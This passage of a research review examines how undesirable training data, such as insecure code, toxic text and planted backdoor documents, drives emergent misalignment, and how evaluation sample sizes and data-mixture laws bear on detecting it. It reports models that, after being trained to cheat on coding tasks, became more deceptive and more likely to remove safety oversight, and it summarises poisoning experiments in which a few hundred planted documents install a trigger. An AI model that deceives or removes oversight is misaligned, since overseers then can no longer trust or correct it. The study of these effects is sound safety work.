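The toxic persona feature is better evidence because changing it changes the model's behavior. It was also more active in a GPT-4o model that Wang and colleagues had fine-tuned to cheat on coding tasks. That model scored 0% on the misalignment test, but in further tests it was more deceptive than a comparison model and more likely to remove safety oversight.

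However, the feature doesn't always activate when a model misbehaves. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on answers written by people, some models became slightly incoherent and gave misaligned answers while the feature stayed mostly inactive. The feature perfectly separated aligned from misaligned models in the main experiments, but the researchers had selected it using some of those models, so a new kind of damage might not activate it.

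Other features may help. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes a feature linked to explanatory writing. Its activity fell more than any other feature's in misaligned models, and strengthening it brought their misalignment score below 1%.

A more active persona feature at a 5% share shows that the data is pushing the model in a direction that leads to misalignment at higher shares, but it doesn't prove that the model will do harm. The results with cues suggest that the feature may also indicate misalignment that is already present at 5% and appears only with certain cues, since 5% insecure code activated the feature in one study and caused conditional misalignment in the other. But the harmless part of the data was secure code in the first study and chat in the second. Measuring both effects in the same models would show whether they occur together.

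A stricter test is whether the internal sign appears before the behavior. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tracked activations during training. In 20 of the 24 runs where behavior became dangerous, its monitor raised an alarm at or before that point. Because this count includes alarms raised at that point, some may have given no advance warning. The monitor may also need recalibrating before use elsewhere. The study recommends it as a lightweight way to decide when to run behavioral tests.

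In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's activations on test questions before fine-tuning help predict how aligned its answers will be afterwards. A monitor that appears to detect damage from undesirable data may therefore partly be detecting which questions the model was already likely to answer badly.

Good behavior early in fine-tuning may not show that a model is safe either. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that models had learned, on average, 93% of the insecure-coding task before emergent misalignment appeared, and proposed stopping training before it does. But a model that has learned to write insecure code might already misbehave when a prompt contains a coding cue, so a developer should test for that before relying on early stopping.

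### How many answers a test needs

Even with the right questions, a test can miss rare misbehavior. Suppose a developer asks 44 questions, samples ten answers to each and finds no misaligned answers among the 440. If the true misalignment rate is *p* and the answers are independent, the chance of this result is

(1 − *p*)⁴⁴⁰

This chance falls to 5% when *p* is 0.68%. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.7%, but a model with that rate would still give about 7,000 misaligned answers in a million. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of answers tested.

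*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a two-sided version, the Clopper–Pearson interval, whose upper limit here is about 0.8%. The lower limit is zero whenever the sample contains no harmful answers, so the result can't distinguish rare misbehavior from none.

Comparing two models takes more answers. For misalignment rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number needed from each model is approximately

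(1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (its power). Distinguishing a rate of 1% from one of 2% takes about 2,300 answers per model.

Smaller differences are even harder to detect. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5% takes 4,670 prompts per model. HarmBench, a widely used set of 400 harmful requests, would detect that drop only 18.7% of the time.

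These calculations assume independent answers, but a model tends to misbehave on particular questions. *Conditional misalignment* repeated its experiment on code for teaching and found an average cued rate of 8.0% across eight questions. The rate was 30.4% on a question about gender roles, 16.5% on one about the model's greatest wish and 14.4% on one about ruling the world, so it must have been close to zero on average for the other five.

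That pattern implies a correlation of about 0.15 between answers to the same question. With *m* answers per question and a correlation of *ρ*, the number of answers needed grows by a factor of about

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Distinguishing a 1% rate from a 2% rate would take about 5,400 answers per model with ten answers per question, and about 37,000 with 100 answers per question. A developer therefore learns more from new questions than from more answers to the same ones. Giving both models the same questions recovers some of the lost precision. The correction for repeated answers is unnecessary if the developer only wants to know the rate on those exact questions, but users will ask other questions too.

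### Variation between training runs

Collecting more answers from one model measures that model's behavior more precisely but gives little information about models from other training runs. In the experiment on suppressing the Hitler persona, the researchers gave models trained from different seeds a system prompt that told them to be funny when roleplaying. Some never gave their name as Hitler, while others did so up to 90% of the time.

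If a developer trains *k* models and samples *n* independent answers from each, the uncertainty in the average rate (its standard error) is approximately

√(*σ*²/*k* + *p*(1 − *p*)/(*kn*))

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the true rates across seeds. Sampling more answers shrinks only the second term. If *σ* is 2 percentage points and the developer trains three models, the standard error can't fall below about 1.2 points.

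Error bars that treat all the answers as one large sample can therefore be too narrow. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), a study of models that learned to cheat in reinforcement learning, also reports an analysis that reduces each run to a single score and compares the runs. With five runs in each of two groups, the smallest p-value its test can produce is 0.008. Most of the insecure-code results come from only three runs per group, for which the same test can't produce a p-value below 0.1, so even a very large effect would miss the usual 0.05 cut-off for statistical significance.

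Three runs are still convincing when GPT-4o's rate rises from below 0.4% without the Python prompt to 22.3% with it, because the same models gave both sets of answers. Three runs are much less useful for deciding whether training on 5% undesirable data raised the rate of a rare behavior by one percentage point.

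## Does the share or the number of undesirable examples matter?

Developers usually test a dataset on a small model before paying for a large run. The result carries over only if the small run matches the large one in whatever determines the effect, such as the share or the number of undesirable examples. Suppose the small run uses 10 billion tokens, of which 0.1%, or 10 million, are undesirable. With the same mixture, a run of 10 trillion tokens contains 10 billion undesirable ones. The small run gives a fair forecast if behavior depends on the share, but not if it depends on the count, because the large model sees a thousand times as many undesirable tokens. If an attacker can plant only a fixed number of pages, their share shrinks as the corpus grows.

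Repetition complicates the comparison, as it also does in experiments on data-mixture laws. What a model actually receives is a number of exposures, meaning the times training presents an undesirable example, repeats included:

exposures = share × total examples processed

In a single pass through the data, the model sees each undesirable example once, so the number of exposures equals the number of undesirable examples. If training lasts a fixed number of steps and repeats a small dataset to fill them, the number of exposures depends on the share of undesirable examples, regardless of how many different ones there are.

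### Planted triggers

The best evidence that the number of undesirable examples matters comes from Souly and colleagues, who pretrained 72 models to test whether clean text weakens a planted trigger. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Each size was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that uses compute efficiently, and the two smallest sizes were also trained on half and double that amount. The researchers planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training data and ran every combination with three random seeds.

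With 250 documents, the trigger worked about equally well at every size. With 100, it didn't work. The 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 in total, and the largest run used 260 billion tokens. The share was therefore

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

or about one token in 620,000.

In an experiment that took less compute, the researchers resumed the training of Pythia-6.9B, an open model, with planted examples making up 0.1% to 5% of the data. Models that had seen the same number of planted examples behaved similarly, whatever the share. They needed somewhat more examples to learn the behavior when many fell in the same training step, so even here the number of examples was not the only factor.

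Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of planted examples needed. An equation they fitted to the Llama results implies that a dataset 100 times larger needs only three or four more planted examples. They caution that other equations could fit the same data.

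The extra examples in these larger datasets were ordinary instructions. For each planted example, the Llama datasets also contained one refusal of a harmful request without the trigger. The planted examples therefore always made up half of the harmful requests, so the experiment can't show what adding more refusals would have done.

The number of examples needed also varies with the training setup. In one series of experiments with GPT-3.5 Turbo, it varied more than fourfold with the learning rate. A behavior planted in pretraining also may not survive later training. When Souly and colleagues trained their poisoned Pythia model on examples of the opposite behavior, the trigger almost stopped working. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect of a 0.1% share after full post-training differed widely between kinds of trigger. The planted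 behavior appeared at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts for one kind and 10.5% for another.

### Unsafe images

For image generators, the share of undesirable examples mattered more than the number. *No Safe Dose* trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter model separately on each of seven collections of captioned images, using an automated judge to label the unsafe images. It then gave each model 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of them meant to draw out unsafe images.

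| Training images | Unsafe share | Unsafe images, including copies | Unsafe outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.9 million | 0% | 0 | 16.6% |
| 7.9 million | 1.2% | 96,000 | 20.6% |
| 8.2 million | 5% | 412,000 | 25.5% |
| 8.6 million | 9.6% | 829,000 | 26.4% |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 12,100 | 21.5% |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 1,200 | 23.5% |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 26.2% |

In the four large collections, unsafe output rose with the share of unsafe images and then leveled off. Raising the share from zero to 1.2% added about four percentage points, while raising it from 5% to 9.6% added less than one. On the 1,000 harmless prompts, every model produced about 1% unsafe images, so the share mattered only for prompts likely to elicit unsafe images.

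The 16.6% rate at a zero share apparently occurs because the models can compose unsafe pictures from individually safe elements. Unsafe training images that the judge missed are not the main cause. When the researchers removed every image that any of four judges flagged, the rate fell only to 13.6%. When they trained on filtered real photographs instead of synthetic images, it rose to 23.1%.

The smaller collections help distinguish the effect of count from that of share. At a 1.2% share, training on 1 million images instead of 7.9 million cut the number of unsafe training images to an eighth, but the two models' rates differed by no more than chance would explain. With 100,000 images, the rate was higher despite the far lower count, which the researchers attribute to the lack of variety in such a small collection.

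A model trained on 1 million images, 96,000 of them unsafe, had an unsafe output rate of 26.2%, compared with 20.6% for a model trained on 7.9 million images that included the same 96,000. The large collections with 5% and 9.6% unsafe images contained extra copies of those 96,000. All four models were therefore trained on the same distinct unsafe images, yet their unsafe output rates ranged from 20.6% to 26.4%.

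These comparisons don't separate the effect of the share from the effect of the number of exposures, because every model processed 25.6 million images. The model with 96,000 unsafe images in a collection of 1 million processed each one about 26 times, while the model with the same unsafe images in the larger collection processed each about three times.

To separate the effect of share from that of number, the researchers trained another model at a 0.6% share for twice as long. Doubling its exposures barely changed its rate, from 18.4% to 18.8%. By then it had seen unsafe images about 310,000 times, as often as the 1.2% model had during its training. On the same 4,000 prompts, the 1.2% model scored 20.0%, and a repeat with another seed scored 19.7%. These results point to share rather than number, but the gap between the 0.6% and 1.2% models is only about one percentage point, and each rate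 has a standard error of about 0.6. The researchers therefore limit their conclusion to a fixed training budget.

The result carried over to a model with three times as many parameters. Its rates were 16.3% at a zero share and 19.7% at a 1.2% share, close to those of the smaller model.

The exact shape of the curve is less certain. The researchers fitted a formula in which added harm reaches half its maximum at a share of 1.2%. The formula has four adjustable parameters, and the seven models cover only four shares, so a close fit is weak evidence for that shape. They also say the formula successfully predicted the result for the last model in the table, but they had already fitted it to another model with the same share.

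The overall share also doesn't show how much each kind of unsafe image contributed to the increase. Weapons made up 37.5% of the unsafe images in the original collection but accounted for only 0.8 points of the four-point increase, while nudity made up 27.9% and accounted for 1.8 points.

### A trace in the weights

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, separated share from count in language models, but measured the models' parameters instead of their behavior. They first trained reference models on only harmful compliance, only refusals or only ordinary tasks. They then described how fine-tuning had changed a new model as a combination of the harmful and harmless reference changes, with weights *h* and *b*, and computed

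score = *h* / (*h* + *b*)

They fine-tuned four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 50, 100 or 200 examples, of which 0% to 100% showed harmful compliance. Dataset size hardly affected the score when the share was held fixed, but a higher share always gave a higher score at a given count. Share alone explained 92% to 97% of the variation in scores, compared with 61% to 76% for count alone.

This experiment is weaker evidence than it appears that the number of harmful examples doesn't matter. Every run lasted 100 steps of 16 examples, so the model processed 1,600 examples, counting repeats. Twenty harmful examples in a set of 50 led to 640 harmful exposures, while the same 20 in a set of 200 led to 160. The experiment shows that the number of *different* harmful examples mattered little, but it can't separate the effect of share from that of total exposures because the two rose together.

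The score is also a proportion, so if longer training strengthened the harmful and harmless changes equally, the score would stay the same even if the model became more dangerous. In a separate test on models trained on one kind of data at a time, higher scores were associated with more harmful answers under attack, with rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.93. But Bao and colleagues did not report results on harmful answers for the runs that separated share from count.

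### Facts that a model never learns

A model can also fail to learn from a large amount of text because that text makes up too small a share of its training data. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed ordinary web text with invented biographies, each giving a person's birth date, birthplace, university, major and employer. They tested how many of these facts the models could recall.

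A 70-million-parameter model trained with 320,000 biographies recalled almost nothing from them when they made up 25% of the text or less. Above 30%, recall improved steadily. For a 410-million-parameter model trained with 1.28 million biographies, recall rose from almost nothing at a 30% share to about 80% at a 40% share.

Longer training hardly helped below the critical share. At a 20% share, the researchers trained the smaller model until it had seen each biography about 3,000 times, and its recall was still near zero, so the number of exposures would have been a very poor predictor of recall here.

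Gu and colleagues explain this with a model that can store only a limited amount of information, *M*, and minimizes its average prediction error within that limit. They compare the benefit of storing one more bit about the biographies with that of storing one more bit about the web text.

Suppose biographies make up a share *r* of the text, and each fact comes up with probability *p* within them. The model then needs a given fact with probability *rp*, so one bit spent on that fact reduces the average loss by

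*rp*

For web text, loss usually falls with capacity according to a power law, *C* + *A*/*M*^α, where *C*, *A* and α are constants. Each extra bit therefore helps less than the last. Since web text makes up 1 − *r* of the mixture, the benefit of one more bit is

(1 − *r*) × α*A* / *M*^(α+1)

If using another bit for the web text is worth more than *rp*, the model does best to use all its capacity for the web text and store none of the facts. Once *rp* is larger, the facts become worth storing. They all have the same value per bit, so the model begins to learn many of them as their share of the data rises through a narrow range. Training for longer on the same mixture changes neither value, so the model may still learn none of the facts after thousands of repeats.

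When *r* is small, the frequency at which a fact becomes worth storing is proportional to

1 / *M*^(α+1)

The researchers tested this with biographies that appeared at different frequencies. They estimated α at 0.283 from the web-text loss, which gives a predicted exponent of 1.283, and the measured exponent was 1.152. By these exponents, a model ten times larger should learn facts 14 to 19 times rarer.

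The argument also implies that discarding some facts can improve recall, because the remaining ones then appear more often. Trained on all the biographies, the 410-million-parameter model recalled almost nothing at shares up to 30%. Keeping a quarter of the biographies raised recall to 23.5%, and keeping half raised it to 37.5%, but keeping 62.5% left it near zero.

These facts were harmless, and their shares were much higher than those of most undesirable data. But how often each fact appears matters more than the whole dataset's share of the mixture, so a small set of facts could pass the threshold at a far lower share. A small test model might therefore learn almost nothing from a collection of dangerous facts that a larger model would memorize from the same mixture.

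### Does competition explain the difference?

According to *Conditional misalignment*, dilution has limits because harmless data counteracts a general change but not one tied to a cue. The same explanation may apply here. If so, the effect of undesirable examples should depend on their share when they teach a general tendency, since the rest of the training text counteracts it, and on their number when they teach a response to a rare trigger, since the other text doesn't.

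A simple case shows why this would make a difference. Suppose a model sees many identical prompts, a share ε of them with bad answers, and learns to answer badly with probability *q*. Its average loss is

−(1 − ε) log(1 − *q*) − ε log *q*

The training loss is smallest when the model's probability of undesirable behavior, *q*, equals the share of undesirable examples, ε. Making the dataset 100 times larger with the same share doesn't change this value of *q*. But if a trigger marks every undesirable example, the model can fit all the data whatever the share, once it has seen enough triggered examples to learn the rule.

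Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it fits the results from mixtures of insecure code and chat. GPT-4o's misalignment with a coding cue barely rose as the share of insecure code increased from 20% to 90%. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports a similar pattern for bad medical advice tied to a trigger. When the researchers raised the proportion of benign data from zero to the highest they tested, misalignment with the trigger fell only from 22.8% to 18.5%. Without the trigger, it never exceeded 0.5%.

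Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, continued training four Qwen2.5 models on true and false answers to the same questions, with no trigger attached to the false ones. The models preferred the false answer 5% to 9% of the time when 10% of the training examples were false, 27% to 33% when half were, and more than 55% when at least 90% were. However, all runs had the same number of steps, so the number of times a model saw false answers also rose with their share.

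A trigger may not be necessary if little else in the data contradicts the false claim. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained a Qwen3.5 model on 100 passages that misreported arrests for arson during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. The passages made up 1.76% of a 256,000-token training set. Across three seeds, the trained models made the false claim about arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 1 of 36 after neutral training. The study didn't vary share and count separately, so it doesn't show whether 100 passages would have the same effect in a much larger set.

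The capacity argument could also explain the planted-trigger result. Souly and colleagues mostly increased model size and training text together. Under Gu and colleagues' power law, a model about 22 times larger, trained on 22 times as much text, should need only 42% to 63% as many appearances of a fact as the smaller model. A document count that worked for the smallest model would then also work for the largest, even if the effect depended on the documents' frequency rather than their number.

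The runs that changed only the amount of text are evidence against this. If the documents had to appear at a fixed frequency, a model trained on four times as much text would need four times as many of them. But 100 documents were too few even with the smaller amount of text, and 250 were enough with the larger, so the number required grew by less than 2.5 times. A simple triggered rule probably takes up so little of a model's capacity that the capacity limit never matters.

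Even when the share of undesirable data is the right quantity to track, a curve measured on a small model may not hold for a large one. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the pretraining text of OLMo-style models and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The damage grew roughly as a power of the corrupted share, but the exponent and the overall level of damage both changed with model size and training time. A developer who kept the share the same in a small run and the full run could still misjudge the damage in the full run.

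### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have varied share and count separately and measured the effect on untriggered misbehavior in language models. Wang and colleagues always used 6,000 examples, so a 25% share of wrong health advice was also 1,500 wrong answers, and either the share or the count could have been what mattered.

Lu and colleagues found that the same amount of safety text did less to protect refusals when it came after more pretraining. This is the closest evidence on general behavior. It looks like an effect of share, though a model that has trained for longer may also be harder to change.

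A direct test could fine-tune four models. Two would train on sets with 300 bad answers, making up 25% of 1,200 examples or 5% of 6,000. The other two would train on sets with 1,500 bad answers, making up 25% of 6,000 examples or 5% of 30,000. Models with the same share should behave alike if share drives misalignment, and models with the same number of bad answers should behave alike if count does. Larger sets also mean more training steps, so each model should train for one pass and be compared with a model trained on a clean set of the same size.

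The experimenters should run the test twice, once with the bad examples mixed into correct answers to the same kinds of question and once with them mixed into unrelated chat. If the competition explanation is right, the share of bad examples should matter more in the first version. In the second, including a cue from the bad examples in the prompt should reveal an effect that depends mainly on the number of bad examples.

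A test of whether the share or the number matters would also need several random selections of bad examples. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* reports that removing 20% of the bad examples lowered misalignment by 5 percentage points or raised it by 10 percentage points, depending on which ones the researchers removed. The share and number of bad examples would have fallen by the same amount in both cases.

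For rare undesirable text in pretraining, a developer could run two small tests, one with the share planned for the full run and one with the full planned number of examples. If more undesirable text always does more harm, the first test should underestimate the effect when the number matters, and the second should overestimate it when the share matters. Similar results would suggest that the choice between share and number makes little difference, unless the larger model crosses a capacity threshold that the small one could not reach.

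## Can data-mixture laws predict a change in safety behavior?

Small test runs save money only if a developer can use them to predict results for a mixture or model size that nobody has trained yet. Data-mixture laws do this well for loss, a model's average error in predicting text. Nobody appears to have published a similar law for toxicity, refusal or misalignment and tested it on data shares or model sizes that weren't used to fit it. The loss formulas are the obvious starting point for such a law, but there are several reasons they may not predict behavior.

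### An exponential formula for loss

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Laws*, began with mixtures of web pages and computer code. They trained models of 70 million and 160 million parameters on mixtures with 25% to 75% code, then measured the loss on each kind of text separately. Once they subtracted a constant, the logarithm of the loss changed in a straight line with the proportion of that kind of text in training, so the loss itself follows an exponential curve. For mixtures of *M* sources, they extended this to

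*L* = *c* + *k* exp(*t*₁*r*₁ + *t*₂*r*₂ + … + *t*ₘ*r*ₘ)

Here *L* is the loss on test text from one source, and *r*ⱼ is the proportion of the training text that comes from source *j*. The constant *c* is the loss that no change of mixture can remove, and *k*, which is normally positive, scales the rest. Training on source *j* lowers the loss if *t*ⱼ is negative and raises it if *t*ⱼ is positive. Each test source has its own *c*, *k* and *t* values.

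The researchers fitted the formula to 24 mixtures of code, books and web pages and used it to predict the loss for eight others. The average error was 0.037 on code, 0.007 on books and 0.008 on web pages. Always guessing the middle of the observed range would have given errors 13 to 24 times as large.

Training dozens of large models to fit the formula would defeat its purpose, so Ye and colleagues extrapolated from small ones. They trained models of 70 million to 410 million parameters on 20 mixtures, using 30 billion tokens per run. For each mixture, they fitted a curve to the loss during training and extended it to 100 billion tokens. They then fitted another curve across model sizes and extended it to 1 billion parameters, which gave an estimated loss for a large model on that mixture. Finally, they fitted the exponential formula to the 20 estimates and used it to predict the loss for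 mixtures in between.

To test the formula, the researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter model on the mixture with the lowest predicted loss. It needed 73% as many steps to match a model trained on the standard mixture. Reaching its final loss with the standard mixture would take an estimated 48% more training. This shows that the formula found a good mixture, which is easier than accurately predicting the loss of every mixture.

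### Adding model size, or doing without a formula

Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, put the mixture, the model size and the amount of training text into one equation. Their additive law is

*L* = *E* + 1/(*C*₁*h*₁^γ₁ + … + *C*ₘ*h*ₘ^γₘ) + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

The *h* values are the proportions of the sources, *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens and *E* is a constant. The fraction after *E* is the effect of the mixture. Each *C* sets how useful a source is, and each γ sets how the benefit changes as that source's proportion grows. The last two terms shrink as *N* and *D* grow, at rates set by α and β.

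In the additive law, the best mixture is the same at every scale. The researchers also fitted a joint law, in which *A* and *B* depend on the mixture:

*A* = (*a*₁*h*₁ + … + *a*ₘ*h*ₘ)^δ

*B* has the same form with its own constants, so the best mixture for a large model can differ from the best one for a small model.

The researchers fitted both laws to language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and tested them on models of 3 billion and 7 billion. The additive law's average error ranged from 0.31% of the loss on C4 to 4.45% on Wikipedia. The joint law cut the Wikipedia error to 2.09% but raised the error on code from 1.17% to 2.51%. Ten to 20 mixtures were enough for a good fit.

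In *RegMix*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained 512 tiny models, each with 1 million parameters and its own mixture of 17 sources. They then used regression to predict loss from the proportions, without assuming a formula. They tested the predictions by ranking 64 models that were a thousand times larger and trained on other mixtures. A method that combines many small decision trees had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the true order, compared with 0.88 for ordinary linear regression. All the tiny runs together took about 2% of the compute of one large run.

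RegMix relies on mixtures ranking in the same order at every scale, but Ye and colleagues cite studies in which the order changed. In *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026), the best mixture for larger models had more text rich in facts and less math and code. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) show theoretically in *When do data mixtures improve scaling laws?* that the mixture can affect both the level of the loss and how fast it falls as data is added. If the loss falls at different rates for two mixtures, the one with the lower loss in a small run can have the higher loss in a large one.

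Other recent results are mixed. *Olmix* (2026) compared several kinds of regression and found that a form like Ye and colleagues' best predicted loss on held-out mixtures. With 118 small runs, the correlation between predicted and actual values was about 0.80, which is useful but well short of the best published figures. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (Dai and Zheng, 2026) derived a law from the idea that specialized skills compete for a model's limited capacity. This law had lower errors and fewer constants to fit than the earlier formulas, which the paper describes as black boxes that may not carry over to other datasets.

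This work covers ordinary text in fairly large proportions. Shukor and colleagues kept every source above about 10% in their fitting mixtures. Undesirable data usually makes up a few percent of a corpus, so a developer who applied their law to it would be extrapolating, even if they only wanted to predict loss.

### Which curves the formulas can produce

Suppose a developer replaces a share *s* of a clean mixture with toxic text and leaves the clean sources in the same proportions to one another. The sum inside the exponential becomes *a* + *bs*, where *a* is its value for the clean mixture and *b* is the toxic text's *t* minus *a*. The law is then

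*L*(*s*) = *c* + *k* exp(*a* + *bs*)

For a single test source, the exponential law's prediction either rises throughout or falls throughout as *s* grows, depending on the sign of *b*, so it can't change direction.

It can produce one for an average over several test sources. Suppose forum posts become easier to predict as the share of toxic text grows, and encyclopedia articles become harder. Apart from a constant, the average loss is

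*P* exp(−*us*) + *Q* exp(*vs*)

where *P* and *Q* combine the weight of each test source with the size of its variable loss, and *u* and *v* are the rates at which one loss falls and the other rises. The average is lowest where the two changes cancel, at

*s* = ln(*Pu*/*Qv*) / (*u* + *v*)

If this value lies between 0 and 1, the curve is U-shaped. The position of the minimum depends on how much the developer cares about each kind of text.

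Safety training involves a similar trade-off. Zhang and colleagues found in *DataRx* that mixtures that made models safer generally also made them refuse more harmless requests. A developer who added the two failure rates might find the lowest total at an intermediate share of safety data. But the toxicity curve in the OLMo-1B sweep shows results from a single test, so weighting different goals doesn't explain why it turned upward.

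One could still model a toxicity score as a sum of hidden parts, some falling and some rising. Ye and colleagues do something similar when they don't know which sources a test set contains. With two hidden parts, the formula has five constants, but the sweep tested only six shares, including zero, and DPO scores are available here for only five of them. A close fit would therefore be almost no evidence that the formula was right.

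Curves that level off are also a problem. With *k* positive, the exponential law always bends upward, so any harm that rises with the share of undesirable data must rise faster and faster. It can't reproduce the rate of unsafe images in *No Safe Dose*, which climbed quickly at low shares and then leveled off. The additive law can bend in more ways, but if its *C* values are positive, every source reduces the loss, so toxic text could do harm only by replacing something more useful.

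### Very small shares

The shape matters less if the share is small enough. Any smooth curve looks straight over a short distance, so near zero

*L*(*s*) ≈ *L*(0) + slope × *s*

For the exponential law, the slope is *kb* exp(*a*). A developer could measure the change in a behavior at a 2% share and expect half that change at 1%. Measuring at a larger share makes the effect easier to distinguish from chance variation between runs, but the straight line becomes less accurate.

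This shortcut works only if the curve is smooth, and Shukor and colleagues' formula isn't smooth at zero when γ is below 1. With γ at 0.5, for example, cutting a source to a quarter of its proportion only halves its contribution to the sum. A very small share of text would then have a much larger effect than a straight line through the results at higher shares would suggest.

Damage can also rise very slowly at first as the share of corrupted text grows. Halder and colleagues proved that if a model has reached the best possible loss on clean text, and everything varies smoothly, a small share of corrupted text does damage in proportion to the square of the share. Halving the share then cuts the damage to a quarter. This is because a small step away from the lowest point of a smooth curve barely changes its height. In their pretraining runs, the damage instead grew as a fractional power of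 the share.

The proof concerns loss on clean text, which training directly minimizes. Pretraining doesn't minimize toxicity or misalignment, so we have no similar reason to expect their slopes to be zero. Multiplying the slope by the share of undesirable data gives a reasonable first estimate of a gradual change in behavior, but the slope has to come from the same kind of text and a similar model.

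### A worked extrapolation

The OLMo-1B sweep can illustrate what happens when someone applies a loss formula to a safety score. Suppose a developer has tested the models after DPO at 4chan shares of 0%, 5% and 10%, and wants to know what would happen at 15% and 20%. With *c* set to zero, the exponential law is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. For the three Toxigen scores, the best-fitting line gives

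score = 39.3 × exp(−0.0348*s*)

with *s* in percent. The table compares its predictions with the measured scores and does the same for Real Toxicity Prompts, where the fitted formula is 29.8 × exp(−0.0824*s*).

| 4chan share | Toxigen: formula | Toxigen: measured | Real Toxicity Prompts: formula | Real Toxicity Prompts: measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (fitted) | 39.3 | 38.86 | 29.8 | 29.67 |
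| 5% (fitted) | 33.1 | 33.91 | 19.7 | 19.85 |
| 10% (fitted) | 27.8 | 27.45 | 13.1 | 13.02 |
| 15% (predicted) | 23.4 | 26.88 | 8.7 | 13.19 |
| 20% (predicted) | 19.6 | 29.34 | 5.7 | 15.97 |

On Real Toxicity Prompts, the formula fits the first three scores to within 0.2 points, but at 20% the measured score is nearly three times the prediction. On Toxigen, the prediction at 20% is a third too low.

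Changing the constant *c* wouldn't fix the formula. In both tests, a positive *c* would fit the first three scores worse, and the curve would still fall at every share. A straight line is less accurate than the formula on Toxigen, predicting 22.0 and 16.3.

Extrapolation predicted loss much better in the same models. A straight line through the first three loss values after DPO predicts 2.73 at 15% and 2.74 at 20%, and the measured values were 2.74 and 2.75. This was an easy test because the loss hardly changed, but a developer who checked only the loss would have concluded that extrapolation worked.

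The predictions improve once the fitted data includes the point where the curve starts to flatten. A quadratic fitted to the scores at the first four shares predicts 26.7 on Toxigen and 17.4 on Real Toxicity Prompts at the 20% share, both within three points of the measured scores. But a researcher would choose a quadratic only after seeing the curve flatten, and the first three scores show no sign of flattening.

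This is only an illustration, because Ye and colleagues designed their formula to predict loss and each score comes from only two training runs. But the formula misses the upturn on Real Toxicity Prompts by far too much for rounding or the fitting method to be the cause.

### From loss to behavior

A developer could instead predict loss first and then use it to predict behavior. Researchers already do this for ability tests. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* describes earlier work that converts loss into test accuracy with an S-shaped curve, but it notes that lower loss doesn't always mean higher accuracy.

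When a developer uses a data-mixture law to choose training data, the model's performance depends on which text the developer measures the loss on. Shukor and colleagues trained one 7-billion-parameter model on the mixture with the lowest predicted average loss across its training sources, and another on a mixture chosen to minimize loss on OpenHermes, a small set of high-quality text for training assistants. The second model scored 37% on MMLU, a general knowledge test, compared with 32% for the first.

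What to measure is less obvious for safety behavior. A model's loss on toxic text should fall as it trains on more of that text, but this shows only that the model has learned to predict it. After post-training, a model might accurately predict insults in existing text but almost never write them.

A closer measure would compare the loss on a refusal with the loss on a harmful answer to the same request. Small errors in loss become large errors in probability, however. The probability that a model gives to a particular reply of *n* tokens is

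exp(−*nL*)

where *L* is the average loss per token on that reply. An error of 0.008 in *L*, about what Ye and colleagues achieved on web pages, changes the probability of a 100-token reply by a factor of more than two. A mixture law can therefore be excellent by the usual standard and still give a poor estimate of how often a model refuses.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang and colleagues) provides the best evidence for a link between loss and misalignment. In most of its fine-tuning experiments, misalignment rose roughly in line with the fall in the logarithm of the training loss, with some fluctuations. If the same relationship held across mixtures, a developer could use the share of bad advice in a mixture to predict the loss on that advice, then use the predicted loss to estimate the misalignment rate.

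However, the published comparison varied the learning schedule rather than the share of bad advice. The results on conditional misalignment suggest that the link between low loss on the undesirable examples and misbehavior would not hold in diluted data, because those models had clearly learned from the insecure code but seemed well behaved on ordinary questions. A low loss would have predicted misbehavior that didn't show up in their answers to those questions.

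### When post-training changes the order

A law fitted to base models can also misrank the finished models. In the OLMo-1B sweep, DPO reversed the base models' toxicity ranking, so even a perfect prediction of base-model toxicity would have led the developer to choose the wrong mixture.

The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a mixture heavy in narrow or biased sources may make later safety training harder. In the DPO results, a moderate share of at least one such source did not make it harder. Researchers probably have to measure a mixture's effect on post-training case by case.

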